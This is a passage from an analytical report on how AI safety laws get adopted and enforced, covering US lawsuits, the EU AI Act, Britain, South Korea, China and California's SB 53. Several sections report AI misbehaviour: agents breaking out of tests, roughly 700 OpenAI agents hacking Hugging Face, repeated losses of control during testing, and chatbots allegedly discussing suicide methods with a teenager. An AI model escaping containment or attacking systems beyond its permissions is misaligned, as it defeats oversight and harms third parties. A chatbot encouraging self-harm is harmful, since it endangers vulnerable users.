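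The Justice Department would also lose its automatic right to join. To challenge SB 53, it would have to either ask a judge for permission to join a case or bring its own suit, probably on the commerce and preemption grounds in Bondi's memo. The preemption argument is weak as long as Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that a state law could conflict with.

Reports to officials are probably safer in court than published plans. A state can show that its emergency office needs to know about a stolen model, and a confidential report does not make a company address the public. Illinois's audits may survive a ruling against forced disclosure better than the same law's publication requirements, because an inspection regulates what a company does more than what it says. Legislators worried about the training-data appeal could therefore rely less on publication and more on reporting and inspection,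 although outsiders would then be less able to check whether the state was doing its job.

Political support also affects whether a law is challenged in court. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed state frontier AI laws and are unlikely to challenge them. But a single company can bring a challenge, and SpaceXAI has already sued California over a much milder disclosure rule.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

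State frontier AI laws do not create new liability, but people can still sue under ordinary law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn users.

The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to hold at that stage of the case that they were, and she let most of the claims go ahead. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court reviewed her decision and the companies avoided a precedent, as the tobacco companies had.

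The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They said ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI responded that Adam had bypassed its safeguards, violating its terms, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

Families who have lost a child have no trouble establishing standing, but causation is difficult to prove. A jury has to decide how much a chatbot contributed to the death of someone who may already have been ill, much as juries in tobacco cases had to weigh a smoker's own choices.

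States have now sued too, as they did against tobacco. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

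These suits go well beyond child safety. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No state legislature has imposed either restriction.

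After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear how much the suit contributed to the pause, because AI agents breaking out of tests had alarmed the company and the public that summer. The states may struggle to get the orders they want, because a judge normally fits an order to the harm the plaintiff has proved, and a ban on self-improving models would not make ChatGPT safer for a teenager today. Still, the attorneys general could accept limits on development as part of a settlement, which is how the tobacco suits produced rules that Congress had rejected.

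### The suits over slowing down

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court in San Francisco. They asked the court to immediately bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

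The nonprofits' claim rests on California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or break other laws. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, undermining the state's policy of safe AI development and endangering computer systems. As evidence they cite the companies' own warnings and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

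The rules on standing, which determine who may sue, explain why the plaintiffs chose a state court. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use California's unfair competition law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not do so just to sue. The plaintiffs therefore claim that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Federal judges are less receptive to such claims, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug.

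The evidence is a bigger obstacle, because the plaintiffs can document break-ins but are asking the court to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but a judge cannot tell from a chief executive's guess at the odds of disaster which model would cause one. A freeze would also stop harmless improvements, and a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, might address the break-ins.

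The companies can also argue that the decision belongs to elected officials. OpenAI took that position in an earlier federal case in Hawaii, where a resident asked a judge to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show it was safe. OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The argument has some force in California, because the legislature considered limits on dangerous models in 2024 and then enacted a disclosure law, SB 53, instead. The nonprofits can answer that SB 53 does not permit a company to create a nuisance.

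Rosenberg's conditions are mostly missing. There is little precedent for halting an entire line of research, the president opposes binding rules, and a San Francisco judge has no staff who could tell whether a new model is more capable than the last. The suit could still do what McCann described by attracting supporters and, if it gets far enough, making company executives answer questions under oath.

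By contrast, in a separate case, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 for allegedly agreeing to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say that rivals who agree to slow down together break antitrust law and give customers less for their money, but they do not object to a company slowing down alone.

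The plaintiffs would have to prove a real agreement, and public replies to an essay may not amount to one. But even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from discussing a joint pause, because plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Amodei had acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. The safest way to do that is a statute that exempts safety agreements from antitrust law or imposes the same limits on every developer.

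## How adoption differs under other political systems

American supporters of AI safety laws have to win over state legislatures, both parties in Congress and sometimes judges. It is hard to tell from one country which of these a law needs. The European Union adopted binding rules for frontier models in 2024, although its three largest members had objected to them. Britain has no such law, even though its political system gives opponents very few chances to block one. South Korea passed one almost unanimously during a constitutional crisis, and China regulates AI without competitive elections.

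### Why divided power leads to detailed laws

Three institutions share lawmaking in the EU. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, must then agree on a text. Kelemen (2006), in *Federalism and Democratization*, argued that this division pushes the EU towards a US style of regulation.

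Legislators who do not control the executive cannot trust it to carry out a law as they intended, so they write detailed duties and procedures that a court can enforce. Judges can rule boldly because divided politicians rarely manage to overturn a ruling. Letting private parties sue is also a cheap way for a small administration to enforce the law. *The Rise of Eurolegalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) described this pattern in the EU, which then had only about 25,000 staff.

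Other scholars doubted that Europeans would become as litigious as Americans, because national governments and legal traditions would hold them back. *Fashioning Entitlements* (Johnston and Faure, 2007) found that the EU took over environmental policy mainly through legislation. The European Court of Justice helped by making member states carry out laws they had already accepted.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is as detailed as Kelemen would expect, with 113 articles in thirteen chapters. His prediction about private lawsuits fits less well. The Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, and in February 2025 it announced that it would drop a proposed directive to help victims prove that an AI system had harmed them.

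Private suits have a larger role elsewhere in EU law. People can go directly to court over apps that create nude images of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A revised product liability law also covers defective software sold from 9 December 2026. For catastrophic risk, though, the EU relies mostly on a regulator, so supporters there did not need courts to get a law started.

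### Why Europe became stricter than the United States

From the 1960s until about 1990, American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones. David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe then became stricter than the United States, for example on genetically modified food, hormones in beef and hazardous chemicals.

Vogel pointed to a rise in public pressure in Europe after a series of food scares, above all over "mad cow" disease in 1996. American Republicans turned against new regulation after the clean air amendments of 1990, while Europe's centre-right parties often voted for it. The EU also gained power over its members. From 1987, governments could adopt most rules for the common market by a weighted majority, so one reluctant country could no longer block them.

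Other researchers think Vogel's cases exaggerate the change. A team including the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and found only a slight shift towards greater European strictness after 1990. Vogel's account may therefore explain prominent disputes, such as the one over AI, better than it explains European regulation as a whole.

### How the AI Act survived French, German and Italian objections

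The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few, such as social scoring, and imposing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT had made it obvious that the proposal lacked rules for these models. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for duties on their developers.

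France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, shortly before the negotiations were due to end. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 a year later. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were Europe's best hopes of competing with OpenAI, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against the rules.

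France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block the law. A law like this needs the votes of at least 15 governments that represent 65 percent of the EU's population, and four governments can block it if they represent more than 35 percent. The three countries together have about 47 percent.

They settled for a compromise in December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice, which gave the three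 governments part of what they had asked for.

The threshold made the deal easier to accept. The Commission thought at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it, so the heaviest duties would fall on American companies. The chapter was also part of a much larger law, and the governments could not block it without giving up nearly three years of work on the rest, a few months before European elections.

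All 27 governments endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Three weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American technology. Parliament passed the act in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

Vogel's three conditions help explain this result. ChatGPT had alarmed the public, the main parties of the centre-right and centre-left supported the law, and no single government could veto it. But his conditions do little to explain the form of the duties on models, which the location of the companies explains better.

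### What the code of practice added

Independent experts drafted the code over about ten months, taking comments from nearly a thousand participants. They missed the legal deadline of May 2025 and published it on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying it went further than the law.

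The code's safety chapter covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Signatories generally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, and must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must meet the legal duties behind the code either way. The Commission promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

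The code let legislators pass a law before anyone knew exactly how to test a frontier model, which is close to Callander's advice to delegate early. The code also gave opponents another chance to weaken the rules after the vote. The Trump administration objected to the draft in April 2025, and companies commented on every version.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it kept

Opposition to the AI Act grew after its adoption. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cited reports of lobbying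 by American technology companies and of concerns in Washington.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave a practical reason for the delay. Companies can show that a high-risk system is safe by following official technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission who its contact for enforcement would be. Lobbying alone therefore does not explain the delay.

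The Commission wanted the new start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready. Parliament insisted on fixed dates in its negotiating position, which it adopted in March 2026 by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fewer members backed the final deal, which passed on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

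| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
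| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on apps that make nude images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The amendments also cut some duties permanently. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. AI in machinery moved to a separate machinery law, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act overregulates, but still called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

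Other amendments made the law stronger. Parliament added the ban on "nudification" apps, which the Commission had not proposed. The Commission's AI Office gained investigative powers similar to a competition regulator's over many AI systems, including inspections and penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for continuing breaches, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

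The duties on frontier models stayed the same, although the company heads had asked to pause those as well. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

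Who bears the burden of the rules may help explain this difference. High-risk rules would have burdened banks, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state, so every government heard complaints from employers at home. The rules on frontier models burden a few companies, most of them American. But developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, while high-risk systems lacked standards, and this would have favoured the same choice even without lobbying. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also made it harder to argue for delaying the rules on frontier models.

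Veto points usually protect existing law, yet the EU amended the AI Act in eight months after taking three years to pass it. The approaching deadline helped, because companies would have had to comply without standards if the talks had failed. The 2024 elections had also moved Parliament to the right. If party support made European regulation stricter after 1990, as Vogel argued, losing that support could make it more lenient.

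The EU's politics on AI regulation remain unsettled. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking more than 30 companies about safety, security and training data (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). But a plan for industrial AI that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received on 30 November lists simpler rules as one of four conditions for success (IO+, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, 2026). European leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

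### Whether EU rules change what companies do elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argued that companies adopt a strict EU rule worldwide when they cannot afford to leave the European market and a separate product for Europe would cost more than one product for everyone. Foreign governments may also copy the rule into their own law.

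The cost of making a separate product for one market varies greatly between AI rules. If the EU required $50 million of safety tests on a model that costs $1 billion to train, no company would train a second model to avoid them, so users everywhere would get a tested model. If the EU instead required a label that a company could switch on by location for $1 million, only Europeans might see it. Rules about training and testing should therefore spread further than rules about what users see.

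Companies have responded to EU privacy law both by extending its protections beyond Europe and by limiting its reach. When the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main privacy rights to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America would no longer be covered by the regulation.

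For AI, the clearest sign of influence is that companies use the code of practice as a reference point elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept the code in place of California's own requirements. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. 高 reported that OpenAI, a signatory, had extended its marks to audio, though the company might have done so anyway.

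The effect on safety testing is harder to isolate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the code existed, so their frameworks are not evidence that the EU changed anything. xAI would be a better test, since it had done less, but it also faced new laws in California and New York.

Some companies have instead treated Europe separately. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Others seem to have done little to comply even for European users. A year after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, more than 30 companies had neither published one nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

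Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the effect would be strongest for high-risk systems sold by large American companies. The Omnibus postponed those rules, so nobody can test that prediction before December 2027.

### Britain has a majority but no law

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. A British government with a majority that size can pass almost any law. Courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and the unelected House of Lords can normally delay a bill for only about a year. By convention, the Lords also does not block manifesto promises.

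Britain still has no frontier AI law, and the government has repeatedly delayed its bill to create one. The government's first legislative programme mentioned the idea but included no bill. In February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill to avoid antagonising the new Trump administration, and that month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June ministers postponed the bill again, by at least a year, in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright.

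Lack of public support is an unlikely explanation. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72 percent of the British public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. In December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But few voters choose a party on this issue, and the government wanted American investment. Copyright also made the bill riskier, because it set musicians and publishers against technology companies.

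Ministers also had a substitute for legislation in the government's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models with the developers' consent. A law might have strained that cooperation. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, although a developer that refuses faces no penalty.

A government that faces few veto points can pass a bill easily, but that doesn't give it a reason to. If it declines, supporters have no other government to persuade, as in Britain. American campaigners who lost at the federal level could try the California legislature, and state laws then put pressure on Congress.

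### South Korea passed a law with low stakes

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Twelve days earlier it had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, and the two main parties agreed on little else. The law combined 19 separate bills and took effect on 22 January 2026.

Much of South Korea's AI law promotes the industry by supporting research, data centres and start-ups. Its "high-impact" category, which includes AI for medical care, hiring and loans, resembles the EU's high-risk category. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. When the law took effect, officials knew of no Korean model that met the criteria for these safety duties.

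The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could not come before January 2027. Start-ups still complained that the rules were unclear, and civil-society groups said the law did too little for people harmed by AI.

South Korea's own large technology companies, including Naver, Samsung and LG, had little reason to fight a law that cost little and brought subsidies. As in California in 2025, low stakes made adoption easy. Party competition doesn't seem to have made the law stricter. Both parties wanted credit for helping the industry, as was common among the parties in the study of 33 parliaments.

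### China regulates without party competition

China's first binding rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, nearly a year before the AI Act became law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls internet censorship, wrote them with six other agencies. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

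A Chinese government standards committee said in February 2024 that a company should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers should be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks on the committee's list concern content, starting with threats to "socialist values". The list also includes discrimination and privacy violations. These tests are stricter than anything American states require before release, but they do little to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control.

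Industry can weaken Chinese rules without elections or campaign money. The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, the final version asked for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public. The government had just ended a long crackdown on technology companies and wanted economic growth. It put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan.

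Officials who do not have to win elections can act quickly, but they act on what their leaders worry about. Chinese leaders have worried about political control and, increasingly, about falling behind the United States. Catastrophic risk has appeared mainly in voluntary documents, such as a safety framework from September 2025 that discusses loss of control.

### What four cases can show

| | European Union | Britain | South Korea | China |
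|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto points | Several: Commission, Parliament and a minority of governments | In practice one, the cabinet | A few: Assembly committees, Assembly and president | One, the party leadership, after bargaining between agencies |
| Role of courts | Can review the law and fines; did not start the process | Cannot strike down acts of Parliament | Can strike down laws; played no part | Not independent |
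| Party competition | Moderate; broad coalitions pass most laws | Strong, but little of it about AI | Intense, but both parties back the industry | None |
| Domestic AI industry | Small, led by Mistral | Medium, with Google DeepMind in London | Medium, with several large companies | The largest outside the United States |
| Result | Binding duties on frontier models, with large fines | Voluntary testing | Binding duties with tiny fines, suspended for now | Binding tests, mainly of content |

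The first four rows would allow 16 combinations even if each had only two possible values, and these cases cover four of them. A comparison this small cannot measure how much each condition matters.

One case can disprove a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. Britain shows that having few veto points is not enough to get regulation adopted. China shows that governments can bind AI companies without party competition, although its rules mostly serve a purpose other than safety. In the EU and South Korea, legislators acted without a court forcing them to.

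The cases also influenced one another. Korean legislators could draw on the EU's categories, and British ministers were watching the US government. An American government that supported binding rules might have changed the results in Britain and the EU, even if their institutions had stayed the same.

Governments do not always regulate frontier models more strictly when the developers are foreign. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has a frontier law, while Britain, with a much smaller industry, has none. The EU does fit the pattern, with a small industry and the toughest rules of the four.

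## What turns an adopted law into an enforced one

The EU postponed many of its AI rules before they had applied to anyone. Opponents who lose a vote often get another chance to delay or weaken the law, because it needs a start date, detailed rules, money and willing officials before it changes what companies do. Opponents can win on any of these, usually with less public attention than a vote attracts.

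| What a law needs after signature | How opponents can still win | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A start date | Postpone it, then change the law | Colorado replaced its AI Act before the original duties applied |
| Detailed rules | Weaken them while officials write them | The Trump administration and AI companies pressed for changes to the EU's code of practice |
| Staff and money | Give the enforcer new duties without new money | California's Justice Department said it could not enforce SB 53 on its existing budget |
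| Access to information | Narrow what companies must report | SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt |
| Detection of breaches | Limit who can inspect or speak up | SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only some employees |
| Penalties | Cut the fine and leave the rule in place | In 2025 Congress set the fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards at zero |
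| A willing government | Win the next election and stop enforcing | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop most work in 2025 |

A fine deters a company only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose proper safety tests cost a developer $5 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, would not make testing worthwhile even if the state caught every violation. A fine of $10 million would do so only if the chance of paying it were above 50 percent. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so some will test anyway.

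### How carmakers missed the 1970 deadlines and still cut pollution

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount by the 1976 model year. Nobody knew how to meet these limits when Nixon signed the law. Selling a model without an EPA certificate was illegal and carried a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

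The act let the EPA grant a one-year delay if companies had tried in good faith to comply and the technology was not available. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused a delay in May 1972. Carmakers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges thought that a mistaken refusal, which could close factories, would do more damage than a mistaken delay. Ruckelshaus granted the extra year that April but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California.

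The EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit in July 1973. Congress delayed all the limits again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the EPA gave carmakers another year in 1975 because it feared the new pollution controls would emit sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977 companies were about to build 1978 models they could not legally sell, and Congress rewrote the deadlines that August.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | What happened |
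|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Applied from 1981, with exceptions for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress relaxed it to 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 applied from 1994 |

The $10,000 penalty was too large for the government to use against a whole industry at once. Carmakers could miss a deadline together because Congress was not going to close the country's largest manufacturing industry. A regulator that wanted to suspend an AI model might face the same problem if hospitals and banks depended on it.

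Pollution fell anyway, because the interim limits changed what companies built. Carmakers fitted most American cars of the 1975 model year with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA made larger filling stations sell unleaded gasoline from 1974. By the early 1980s better converters also controlled nitrogen oxides, and drivers gradually replaced their older cars. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, report that average carbon monoxide levels in the air have fallen 86 percent over the act's history. Vehicles are the main source of carbon monoxide in cities, so the car standards probably caused much of the decline.

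The carmakers were right that they could not meet the 1975 deadline. But a law that required only what they could already do would have given them little reason to develop catalytic converters.

### Who informs the officials who write the rules

Congress wrote the car limits itself, but legislators often leave such details to an agency, as New York's did in the RAISE Act. Companies that lost in the legislature can then try again while the agency drafts the technical details. A federal agency generally has to publish a draft rule, invite written comments and consider them before it issues the final version.

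Critics of industry worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings reduced the set from 13,698 to 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help classify them.

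In comments of equal length, companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. Universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as companies, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

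The study also found that 42 percent of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. This share did not differ reliably between groups. Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work, and 38 organisations, including universities and civil-society groups, made 55 percent of all self-citations.

These results count against the idea that companies dominate AI rulemaking through the volume of evidence in their comments, but they do not show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Companies can also lobby officials privately. In their comments, they can describe their unpublished systems without citing anything, and officials may value that information more than a list of published papers.

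### California's first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was taking companies' reports through contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Companies can now report incidents through a secure portal, and the largest developers can use it to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule.

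Outsiders cannot yet tell how well companies are complying, because the filings are confidential and the portal's page gives no totals. The state will start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn.

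Officials also have to decide how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of AI policy researchers, predicts that these early decisions will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Companies compete with the state for people who can make these decisions. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and one adviser OpenAI.

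SB 53 did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year, the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a state complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

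Newsom responded on 18 September by asking two agencies to recommend changes to state law within two months. He wanted companies to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he also wanted a shutdown mechanism, which the bill he vetoed in 2024 would have required, and outside checks on developers' safety frameworks.

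California Attorney General Rob Bonta had been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws since 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. His two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53's penalties.

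The investigation produced information that had not become public under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta says the full extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

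Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $200,000 apiece, a trivial sum for a company of its size. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter much more. No court has ruled on the claims.

As of 5 December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. There is too little public information to tell whether this is because companies are complying, the law requires little, or officials have missed violations.

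### New York prepares to start

New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the law's new oversight office, DIGIT, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company.

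Large developers must register through a state portal by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. The centre has $55 million in donations and other capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

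New York has built more of its enforcement system before the start date than California did, partly because its law took effect a year later and because the July attack made AI safety a more urgent subject. Opponents could still weaken the law, since the Justice Department's task force could challenge it in court and companies can contest any rules the office writes.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

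Even a company that publishes everything the law requires may not give outsiders enough evidence to judge whether its models are safe. This problem came up in October 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

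METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

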